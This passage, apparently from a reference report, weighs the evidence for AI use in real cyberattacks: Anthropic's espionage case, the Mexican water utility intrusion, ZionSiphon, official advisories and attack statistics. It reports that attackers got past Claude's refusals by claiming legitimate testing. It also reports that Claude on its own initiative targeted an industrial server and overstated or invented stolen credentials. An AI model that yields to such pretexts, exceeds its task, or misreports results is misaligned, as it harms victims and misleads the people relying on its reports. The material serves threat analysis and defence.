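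A victim's own records can confirm whether a step happened. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reconstructed about 17,600 actions by an AI agent that broke into its systems in July 2026, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. But victims rarely discover the use of AI themselves. In Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring exposed every documented operation. Check Point also describes criminals who steal access keys for AI services, in which case the provider's log would point to the key's owner.

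Published cases may be a poor guide to what skilled groups do with AI, or how often, because attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware and secure their servers leave no account logs or exposed conversations. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the attackers who use AI are careful, and investigators recover the records of 1% of them, compared with 20% of the careless half. About 95% of the documented cases would then involve careless attackers.

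### Anthropic's espionage case

The best-known account based on a provider's logs is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology and financial companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

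The human operators chose the targets and built a software framework that fed Claude one small task at a time. They told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude then explored the networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for instance to approve moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic describes the theft of passwords and data, but no activity on operational technology (OT).

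Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, inferring this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It first reported a peak rate of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The lower rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, but conventional scanning programs can work at least as fast. The speed therefore shows that the attack was automated, but showing that Claude was making the choices requires the content of the logs.

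The percentage also depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, the human share was between 1 and 14%, although the person made the most important decision. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour. If AI did 85 of 100 hours of tactical work and people spent another 100 hours on the framework, AI's share of the whole project would be about 43%.

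Klein also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. This claim about uplift is plausible, but Anthropic had no such team to compare with. If the estimate is right, AI saved the group a great deal of labour, but it may not have been necessary, since a state can usually hire ten hackers.

Security researchers complained that they couldn't verify Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these are technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same people have attacked them. One consultant, quoted by The Stack, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company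 Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but wrote that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers Beaumont better than Tentler or Easterly. Indicators can help a victim confirm a break-in and connect it to the same group, but they can't show how much of the work Claude did. Only the logs can show that, so the public can't verify the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

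There are some reasons to trust Anthropic's account. The company admitted that attackers had tricked its own product, and it volunteered that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. More generally, a log entry in which a model reports a theft doesn't prove that the theft happened.

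The case may not be typical. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have used a private one, and she suspected they wanted to be seen. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes snippets of the attackers' code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, so outsiders can judge a little more for themselves. But Anthropic said it had picked the most notable and novel cases, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such attacks are.

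### The Mexican water utility

In the Mexican case, investigators outside the AI companies found the evidence. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they found a publicly exposed collection of conversations with Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The conversations described break-ins at Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

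Check Point Research reports that the recovered material contained 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI executed, in 34 sessions. That averages about five commands per prompt, so a person was still giving frequent direction. At the start, the attacker claimed to have permission to look for flaws, and Claude objected that an honest tester would not need to delete logs. The attacker later got past Claude's refusals, although Claude still turned down some requests during the campaign.

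One of the victims was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 artifacts (files and other remains of the attack), most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote structured summaries in Spanish.

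The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Within hours, Claude found a server that passes data between the office network and the utility's industrial systems. Although the attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems, Claude identified the server's purpose and its value as a target, then looked for a way in. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and then made two rounds of automated login attempts. All of them failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see what the plant was doing.

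The evidence that the attacker used AI is about as strong as such evidence can be. Outside investigators have the conversations, and Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned accounts, but it said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, which is hard to reconcile with what Gambit and Dragos reported. Both versions could be true if OpenAI meant only the requests it recognised as violations.

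Claude's contribution to the office network intrusion is also well established, because Claude wrote most of the tools and ran commands itself. It contributed to the attempt on the OT system too, by picking out the server and directing the login attempts.

It is much less certain that the attacker needed AI, and the answer may differ for each part of the operation. The techniques were public and many of the weaknesses familiar, so a competent intruder could probably have broken into the office network by hand. It is harder to say whether one person could have attacked so many organisations in about two months without AI, because nobody knows who the attacker was or how skilled they were. The best argument that AI was necessary concerns the OT server. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* states that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and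 that the AI provided it. If so, the attacker might never have noticed the server without AI. But a person who leaves the exploring to Claude has few chances to show what they know, and someone curious about an unfamiliar server can look up its name.

Nobody has reported a physical effect. The attacker's own records are good evidence that the attempt failed, since an attacker has no obvious reason to leave out a success. Confirmation from the utility would be even better evidence, but the utility didn't immediately comment when Gambit published its findings.

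Accounts differ on how many organisations the attacker compromised. Live Science, Cybersecurity Dive and Check Point give Gambit's figure of nine government agencies. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* counts ten agencies and a financial institution, and Dragos counts 11 government organisations plus the water utility. The accounts also disagree on whether the attacker was one person or a small group. Some of the difference in the counts may come from what each source treats as one organisation or as a compromise. Mexico's electoral institute, which Gambit lists as a victim, said it had identified no breach, and the state government of Jalisco denied one. A careful count would separate organisations whose systems the attacker entered, organisations that lost data, and organisations that have confirmed an intrusion or data loss.

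Some commentators made the case sound more serious than the findings support. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) calls it a "strike", although the attacker only reached the utility's office computers. Dragos itself writes that AI helped to develop a "viable" route into the OT system, but every attempt to use that route failed. The recovered records can't support the strongest claim, that the attacker needed AI to find this path.

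### Days or weeks, compared with what?

Dragos says that current models provide no novel capabilities specific to OT, and that Claude cut the development time for the attack tools from "days or weeks" to hours. These claims are compatible, since an attacker can do familiar things faster. Analysts can check the first by examining the tools for anything new. Checking the second requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and Dragos gives no measured comparison.

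Claude's main program for the attack had 17,000 lines of code and 49 modules, and Claude kept repairing and extending it during the intrusion. A person would need a long time to write that much code by hand. But all the modules used publicly available techniques, so another attacker might have downloaded existing tools instead. As an invented example, if Claude took 4 hours, writing the program by hand took 80, and adapting free tools took 8, Claude would be twenty times as fast as writing by hand but only twice as fast as adapting free tools. The comparison with free tools is closer to what a real attacker would do, though those tools may not have adapted to the network as well as Claude's program did.

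The randomised trial with 40 professional testers, described in the previous section, is the nearest thing to a fair comparison. Many more testers reached the internal network with AI than without it, so Dragos is probably right that AI helped, but how much it helped is unknown.

According to the record of the attack, the attacker's AI found the OT-adjacent server within hours of entering the office network. A utility deciding how quickly it must detect an intruder can use that figure without knowing how long a person would have taken. WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing threat information, draws mainly this lesson in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It also says that AI is widening the pool of people who might attack OT, which is plausible, but one attacker is weak evidence for it.

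### Inferring AI use from code and behaviour

Most investigators have neither logs nor conversations and have to judge from what the attacker did. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. The signs included textbook formatting, detailed help text and a severity score that the model had apparently invented (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google did not believe that the criminals had used its own Gemini, and nobody identified the model, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). Because the model is unidentified, investigators cannot compare this evidence with a provider's logs.

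The invented score is the most convincing of these signs, because a person has little reason to make one up. But all three are evidence of how somebody wrote the script. They are much weaker evidence of who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a campaign that affected a transport organisation, government ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. In an April 2026 break-in, the attackers repeatedly failed to collect the data they wanted and tried again with a series of numbered scripts. Unit 42 calls this trial and error consistent with the use of a language model, but hackers numbered their failed scripts long before language models existed. The attackers also hosted a chat interface for AI models on their own server, which is better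 evidence and makes it likely that they used AI in the campaign. Unit 42 infers from the interface and the failures together that a model wrote the scripts that got round the failures. The team says that the attackers left their prompt history exposed, which could show whether a model wrote those scripts, but it cites no prompts for this conclusion.

Evidence of this sort becomes weaker for the claim that matters most as AI becomes more common. Say that AI "enabled" an attack if it was necessary. Let s be the share of AI-written code that looks machine-written, and f the share of human-written code that does. Let u be the share of attackers who use AI even though they could manage without it. An attacker who needed AI must have used it, so the likelihood ratio of machine-looking code for enablement is

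likelihood ratio = s ÷ [u × s + (1 − u) × f]

As an illustration, suppose s is 0.8 and f is 0.1, both invented values. If a tenth of capable attackers use AI, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.7, and a reader who started at a 20% probability that AI enabled the attack would move to 54%. If nine tenths of them use it, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.1, and the same reader would move only to about 22%. If all of them use it, the ratio is 1 and the code is no evidence that AI enabled the attack.

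Machine-looking code is 8 times as likely when an attacker used AI as when they did not (s ÷ f = 8), no matter how many attackers use AI. It can therefore remain a good sign that somebody used a model after it has stopped being a sign that they needed one. When 90% of attackers use AI, however, the code adds little evidence even of use, because a reader would already have expected it.

### ZionSiphon

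ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. It first appeared in a public malware collection on 29 June 2025, days after a war between Israel and Iran, according to The Hacker News (2026). It attracted wide attention only in April 2026, when the security company Darktrace published an analysis. There are no logs or conversations, so the code is the only evidence.

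Darktrace describes a program that spreads on removable media, looks for industrial devices on the local network and tries to change settings on the computers it infects. It was apparently meant to raise chlorine and water pressure to harmful levels. Darktrace noted that parts of it looked incomplete, and Paganini (2026), in *Inside ZionSiphon*, reported that a flaw made it ineffective for the time being. Paganini's wording suggests that a small repair would make the program dangerous.

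Dragos' *ZionSiphon* rejects this view. Dragos had examined the same sample in March and found that the flaw was one of many. The code showed little or no knowledge of desalination or industrial protocols, and Dragos estimated that making it work would easily take months and probably require breaking into the victim's plant for information. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* calls the malware a likely mock-up or non-functional proof of concept. Nozomi argued that even working code would have met physical limits, because the pumps that add chemicals are too small to deliver an extreme dose, and plants have water-quality monitors, safety interlocks and human operators.

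DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) rates the malware slightly higher as ordinary Windows malware, since it can install itself and survive a restart. Dragos found errors in some of those functions too. But DomainTools agreed that the sabotage code can't start, and added that the attacker can't send the malware instructions once it is running. It found no public evidence of a live campaign controlled from outside. By all these accounts, ZionSiphon had no physical effect and could not have had one in its published form.

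The firms that dismissed the malware also supplied much of the argument that it was AI-assisted. Dragos and Nozomi Networks both pointed to file names that don't exist in any real plant and resemble what a language model might guess. DomainTools observed that the water-treatment vocabulary was convincing but the engineering behind it was shallow. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a person who had never seen a desalination plant would also have to guess the file names, so the names are stronger evidence of ignorance about such plants than of AI use. Dragos is fairly confident that a model generated the code, while DomainTools calls the signs "not determinative", which seems closer to what the evidence supports.

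People have drawn opposite conclusions from the signs of AI in ZionSiphon. In Manufacturing Business Technology's *Malware Targets Unique Elements of Industrial Control Systems*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that AI has cut the development time of such malware "from months to days" and that ZionSiphon shows where this leads. But nobody has established how long ZionSiphon took to write, and because it doesn't work, it isn't evidence of how quickly someone could write working malware. In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 6.27.26* (2026), Daniel Schwalbe of DomainTools says the signs of AI suggest a hurried or inexperienced author.

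ZionSiphon's failure isn't reassuring about newer models either. The sample dates from June 2025 at the latest, and nobody knows which model its author used, if any, or how much effort they put into it.

The author may not have been trying to damage a plant. The code contains political messages, including one about poisoning the people of Tel Aviv and Haifa, and DomainTools suggests that the code may have been partly a psychological operation, meant to frighten people once researchers found it. If so, alarmed coverage would have helped the author more than the code did. The messages point towards Iran, but somebody else could have planted them to implicate it.

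### The interests of those who report

Nearly everyone who publishes evidence about AI in real attacks can gain from how readers interpret it. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe. Gambit released its first findings on the Mexican case on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Alongside promotions for its products, Dragos advertises its report on the water utility as the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", although its own analysts found no breach of that environment. Firms can also benefit from expressing scepticism. Dragos and Nozomi Networks compete for customers who worry about industrial systems, and correcting a rival's analysis demonstrates their expertise. Nozomi also updated its product to detect ZionSiphon, while assuring customers that the malware posed no direct risk to them.

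AI companies hold the best evidence and decide who sees it. A report of misuse embarrasses the company whose model the attackers used, but it also advertises the model's capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 report recommends AI for cyber defence and mentions that the company's investigators relied heavily on Claude. A company may also prefer to stress that its safeguards worked, as OpenAI did in the Mexican case. Victims have reasons to deny a breach, or to blame advanced AI for one that basic security measures, such as a better password, would have prevented.

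A statement in these reports can be true and still be weak evidence if the source would have made it anyway. For example, if a security firm would call an incident an "AI attack" 90% of the time when AI played a major part and 60% of the time when it played a minor one, the label has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the firm would report that the attackers failed to reach the OT network in 80% of the cases where they did fail, but in only 5% of the cases where they got in, that report has a ratio of 16. By this standard, the most credible statement in Dragos's account of the water utility is probably that the firm does not currently see autonomous AI attacks disrupting infrastructure, because a company that sells industrial security would gain more from saying the opposite.

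Dragos and Gambit worked from the same recovered files, and most news coverage of the Mexican case repeats one or both of them, so they count as a single source on what those files contain. Anthropic's confirmation that somebody misused Claude adds more than another security firm's reading of the same files would, because Anthropic could compare Gambit's findings with its own records and would presumably have preferred to find nothing. But Anthropic could see only the attacker's side. The utility could check its own systems for signs of the intruder, and its findings would be the most useful evidence still missing.

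## Government warnings and attack statistics

Governments may know more about the use of AI in real attacks than any security firm. Victims report break-ins to them, AI companies can brief them in private, and their intelligence agencies spy on hackers. But officials often publish their conclusions without the evidence, so outsiders can't check those conclusions the way they can check an analysis of recovered files. Attack statistics can also be hard to judge, because it is often unclear what was counted.

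### What an official advisory is for

An advisory is a public notice in which government agencies describe a threat and tell organisations how to protect themselves. Its main purpose is to make people act quickly. Waiting for proof would give attackers more time. An operator who disconnects a controller from the internet because of a mistaken warning usually loses little and is safer from other attackers. Agencies therefore have good reason to issue warnings on evidence too weak for a court or a scientific journal.

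Government agencies may have evidence that they can't publish. It might come from an intercepted message, an informant or a company that spoke in confidence, and publishing it could show the attackers how the agencies were watching them. Readers therefore can't infer much about the strength of the evidence from the fact that it wasn't published. If agencies withheld their evidence in 90% of the cases where it was strong and in every case where it was weak, the likelihood ratio for strong over weak evidence, given that none was published, would be 0.9. That would only slightly lower the odds that the evidence was strong.

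Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the agencies' reputation and wording. Officials usually choose the wording carefully, so it is worth reading closely.

### The Siemens advisory

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. They warned that unidentified attackers were carrying out "reconnaissance and capability development" against Siemens controllers in the United States, using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

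The agencies use different verbs for what they observed, what they infer and what they fear. They report in the present tense that attackers "are" searching for exposed controllers, reading data from them and writing data to them. They "assess" that this is "likely" persistent reconnaissance to prepare for disrupting equipment later. They also list harms that "could" follow, such as injuries, damaged equipment and interrupted services. They don't report that any of these harms has happened, and they identify no victims and give no number of attacks. When they write that "this is not a theoretical risk", they mean that the attackers are active, not that they have caused damage.

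Writing to a controller is the most serious activity on the list, because it can change what the equipment does. The agencies suggest that it was "potentially" for reconnaissance, testing or preparing a later attack, so they were apparently unsure of its purpose. Even reconnaissance would be a concern, because these attackers had gone straight to controllers on the internet without first having to get through an office network.

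The agencies don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They might have recovered the attackers' conversations with a model, received account records from an AI company or judged from the style of the code, and these kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. They also give no level of confidence, although they hedge their judgement of what the attackers intended. They may have left out a hedge because the evidence was good, or because AI-written code was so common by August that they saw no need for one. Because such code was common, the claim is also easy to believe, and a reader who already gave it an 80% probability would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 5 to reach 95%.

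The claim about uplift needs much more support. The agencies write that using AI in this way is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems. They give no figure for the reduction, no method for measuring it and no comparison with similar attackers who lacked AI. The sentence is also about attackers in general, not about whether the people behind this campaign were unskilled or worked unusually fast.

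A reduction in time that is dramatic for a novice may be modest for a specialist. In an invented example, a novice needs 100 hours to write a script by hand and 4 with AI, while a specialist needs 5 by hand and 2 with AI. AI makes the novice 25 times as fast, but the specialist only 2.5 times as fast. The agencies' description suggests that a specialist could have written the scripts without AI, since they relied on public information, freely available software and known flaws. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) notes that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied how such controllers work. If people like that were behind the campaign, AI probably saved them time but gave them little new knowledge. The advisory doesn't name the attackers, so nobody outside government can tell whether they were novices or specialists.

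The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* reports that when journalists asked for more information, several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA. Neither replied before publication, nor did Siemens. The referrals suggest that the five agencies may have relied largely on one agency's evidence. Their joint signature shows that all five accepted the wording, but it shouldn't count as five separate confirmations that AI wrote the scripts.

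The advisory's protective steps, such as making an inventory of controllers, updating them and keeping them off the internet, are still sensible. They would be equally sensible if people had written every script by hand, so a utility can follow them without deciding how much AI helped the attackers.

### How experts reacted

Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, took the warning very seriously. He told The Record that AI had shortened the path from a published flaw to a working script for people who could not have written one themselves. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he said. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks similarly told Axios that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it.

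Proctor also called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half took little effort once the first was done. That may be true of stopping a controller, but it is hard to reconcile with Assante and Lee's argument, described at the start of this reference, that producing a chosen effect requires extensive knowledge of the particular plant.

Others thought AI mattered less than existing security weaknesses. Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, agreed in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that AI makes such scripts much easier to create, but argued that the answer was to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace told Axios that AI gives attackers "more speed and reach" but that old problems remain, including exposed equipment and systems that operators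 can't simply switch off.

These views are mostly compatible. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people can attack and how many controllers they can reach. Proctor and Mueller worry that AI increases the number of attackers, while Czarny wants to reduce the number of reachable controllers, which would help however many attackers there are. None of the four disputed that AI wrote the scripts, but none offered separate evidence for it or measured the time saved. All four work for companies that sell security. Their comments usefully explain how AI could help an attacker, but they add very little evidence that it did so here.

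### How the claim grew in repetition

Some coverage made the warning sound more serious than it was. The table compares the advisory with reports by Infosecurity Magazine, TechRadar (*Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*), Smart Industry (*U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*) and TechInformed.

| Outlet | What it wrote | What the agencies reported |
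|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | Hackers were hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale" | No number of attacks, victims or controllers |
| Smart Industry | Attackers used AI-generated code "to crack" the controllers | Access to exposed controllers with little or no protection |
| TechInformed | "AI will do it for them" | AI helped attackers write scripts |
| Infosecurity Magazine | AI was also helping attackers move further after they got into a controller | AI helped write scripts and tools, with no mention of it guiding that movement |

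Smart Industry's headline is closest to the original, since the agencies did describe access to controllers. But "crack" suggests that AI defeated strong protection.

The largest change appears in an incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The database distinguishes AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it might. It classes the Siemens campaign as an incident because, according to the entry *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the attackers' use of AI "has already resulted in harm or disruption". The agencies reported neither harm nor disruption, and the summary at the top of the entry contradicts the classification by mentioning only a risk of disruption. The entry also lists physical injury among the types of harm, and mobility and autonomous vehicles among the industries, although the agencies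 reported no injuries and didn't name that industry.

An AI system wrote both the summary and the explanation, and a notice on the page warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as the OECD's official view. The system may have taken the agencies' phrase "active threat" to mean that damage was under way. A mistake like this can do more harm than an exaggerated headline, because researchers who use the database for statistics may count the warning as a case of actual harm.

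Claims can also grow when a writer covers separate events together. Axios reported on the advisory alongside the summer's attacks on American water systems and a break-in at a British power plant. The Telegraph had attributed the British attack to Iran-backed hackers and reported that the plant shut down for four days, with no effect on the country's wider power supply. In Axios's account, only the advisory provides evidence that attackers used AI. Axios is right that the AI-generated script targeted a type of device important in the water attacks, but this doesn't show that anyone used the script in them. A hurried reader could combine these events and conclude that AI had shut down a power plant.

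There was some reason to discuss the events together. The agencies noted that attackers were also targeting other makes of controller, although they didn't link the Siemens activity to any other attack. Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. Neither statement concerns whether AI played a part in the attacks that caused disruption.

Other writers kept to what the agencies had reported. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* notes that the advisory mentions no high-impact attacks. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". Retelling can also make events sound milder. SecurityWeek wrote that the earlier attacks caused no confirmed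 disruptions of the water supply, although the FBI and the EPA had reported lost pressure at some utilities. SecurityWeek may have counted only a complete loss of supply as a disruption.

### The FBI notice of 5 December

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that since at least October 2026, attackers have used AI agents in campaigns against organisations around the world to automate several stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft. Some of them used ARTEX, an automated penetration-testing tool that its makers had released and then withdrawn. The FBI had already issued a notice about ARTEX on 13 November, and now calls it one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks.

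The FBI writes "Super Intelligence" where other agencies write "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Nothing in the FBI's description requires such a system, and the campaigns rely on familiar methods such as guessing passwords. The phrase is better read as the FBI's name for AI than as a finding about how capable the attackers' models were.

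The FBI gives three common signs of an AI agent: faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of passwords or keys found during the attack. These signs, like the speed of the attack in Anthropic's espionage case, are better evidence of automation than of AI, since some conventional programs can also vary a failed request or try a stolen password on the next machine within seconds. An agent should differ from a fixed program when it meets something its makers had not planned for, so a record of sensible responses to unusual obstacles would be stronger evidence of AI than speed.

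The evidence for ARTEX is more specific because the tool can leave its own traces, although the FBI notes that ARTEX shares some behaviour with other AI tools and that attackers may alter identifying marks. The FBI drew on its own investigations and on reports from others, and it describes scripts found on the attackers' infrastructure, so investigators seem to have had more evidence than the speed of the traffic. This makes it fairly credible that attackers used such tools, but it is much weaker evidence that they needed them.

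The FBI doesn't name any victims in the notice or give a count. "Multiple critical infrastructure sectors" could mean a dozen organisations or several thousand, and the FBI doesn't estimate what share of all attacks these campaigns represent. The agency's claim of a wider shift may well be right, but the notice doesn't include the figures needed to calculate a trend.

The infrastructure sectors in the notice include government and law enforcement. The activity the FBI describes involves web applications, login systems and cloud services, which are all IT, so the notice is not evidence that AI agents have attacked OT.

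CISA published guidance in the same week. Guidance consists of recommendations to organisations, and it adds to the evidence about attackers only where the agency reports its own observations.

### A "marked rise" in Britain

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

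"Not novel" and "a marked rise" are consistent, because an attacker who uses only old methods can still do more damage by trying them on ten times as many organisations. This is the volume uplift described earlier. The NCSC's statement about good practice also helps operators, because it implies that AI had not made ordinary defences useless against these attacks.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks isn't necessarily a rise in attacks, however. The number of AI-assisted attacks is

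AI-assisted attacks = all attacks × share that use AI

If the total number of attacks stays at 1,000 a month and the share that uses AI rises from 10% to 40%, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises from 100 to 400. Victims are no worse off unless the AI-assisted attacks succeed more often or do more damage than the attacks they replaced.

The number of reported AI-assisted attacks can also rise because investigators look harder. If analysts checked 10% of attacks for signs of AI in August and 30% in November, they would find three times as many AI-assisted attacks even if nothing else had changed. Heavy press coverage and new warnings about particular tools could easily lead analysts to check more often. The NCSC presumably knows how its methods changed, but readers can't tell from the words "marked rise" how large the increase was or whether the agency adjusted it for those changes. The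 rise is probably real, since attacks should become more common as they get easier to carry out, but its size is unknown.

### Japan's October breach reports

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

The increase is larger than it looks because the October figure covers only about half a month. The rate rose almost eightfold, from fewer than 7 reports a day in the spring (200 a month) to about 52 a day. Chance can't explain this rise. At the spring rate, the regulator would have expected at most about 107 reports in 16 days, with typical random variation of around 10 in either direction if the reports were independent.

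But reports of breaches are not always independent, and they are not the same thing as attacks. The number of reports is a product of several factors:

reports = attempts × P(success) × P(discovery and report, given success) × reports per breach

The last factor matters when one company holds data for many others. If attackers break into a payroll provider and 300 of its customers each file a report, one intrusion adds 300 to the count. Suppose attempts double, the success rate stays the same, organisations become 1.6 times as likely to discover and report a breach, and the average breach produces 2.5 times as many reports. Reports then rise eightfold (2 × 1.6 × 2.5), although successful breaches only double.

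Any of these factors could have changed in October. News of attacks makes companies check their systems, and they may then find breaches from months earlier. A change in reporting rules, or in how the regulator enforces them, would also raise the count. A newly discovered flaw in popular software would too, because attackers can exploit it on a large scale with conventional programs. The spring figure also lacks a denominator, such as the number of organisations attacked or the number that had to report.

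Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI, but the basis for this belief is unclear. The forensic cases showed that victims rarely discover AI use themselves, and an organisation reporting a recent breach may not yet know how the intruder got in. The regulator could answer much of the question by publishing how many separate intrusions there were, when they began and what share came through a common supplier or software flaw.

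The NCSC saw its rise from September, and the FBI says the campaigns it describes began in October or earlier. A change in Japanese reporting habits cannot explain what the British and American agencies saw. Together, the three accounts make it likely that attacks increased that autumn, and AI tools are a plausible reason. But a software flaw that affected all three countries could produce the same pattern, and the agencies may have shared information, which would make their accounts less independent.

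The Japanese figures have little bearing on attacks on water or power plants because they come from a privacy regulator, which counts breaches of personal data. They would include the theft of a water company's customer list, but might not include an attack that stopped the company's pumps without exposing anyone's data.

### The withdrawn ransomware figure

The best-known statistic about AI in attacks turned out to have very little support. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper linked to the MIT Sloan School of Management, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed to AI about 80% of ransomware attacks, in which malware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four co-authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cyber risk management.

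The main problem was the definition. The figure, which came from more than 2,800 recorded incidents, counted every attack by a group that the paper classed as an AI user, whether or not the group used AI in that attack. If ten groups carried out 100 attacks each, and eight of them used AI in a tenth of their attacks, counting by group would give 80% (800 of 1,000 attacks), while counting by attack would give 8% (80 of 1,000). If the groups used AI mainly to translate ransom notes, it might have contributed almost nothing to the break-ins themselves.

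Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the paper had no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism.

The denominator, the total number of incidents, was also uncertain because records leave out victims who pay quietly and tell no one. If groups that use AI attack larger companies, whose troubles more often become public, these groups' share of recorded incidents will be higher than their share of all incidents. This error affects even a single year's count, whether or not reporting changes over time.

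Withdrawing the paper removed a reason to believe the 80% figure but didn't show that the true figure was low, so a reader should go back to whatever they believed before seeing it. By late 2026, AI may well be used at some point in 80% of ransomware attacks, because so many people use it for writing and programming. That figure wouldn't measure how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

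## What to publish, what to withhold and whom to tell first

Critics could identify the flaws in the 80% ransomware figure because the working paper described the method for counting attacks. Outsiders can't check a claim published without its method, so it is weak evidence even when it is true. But a complete account of how an AI model broke into a controller could also help other attackers.

This conflict affects only some of the details. Testers can safely report the number of attempts, how much human help the model had and the defences in place. The dangerous details are the instructions to the model, the working attack code and the identity of an unfixed flaw. A reader may need some of these to check that a success was real, for instance that the model didn't take a prohibited shortcut. Testers can publish these details once the flaw is fixed, or show them now to a few people who agree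 to keep them secret.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

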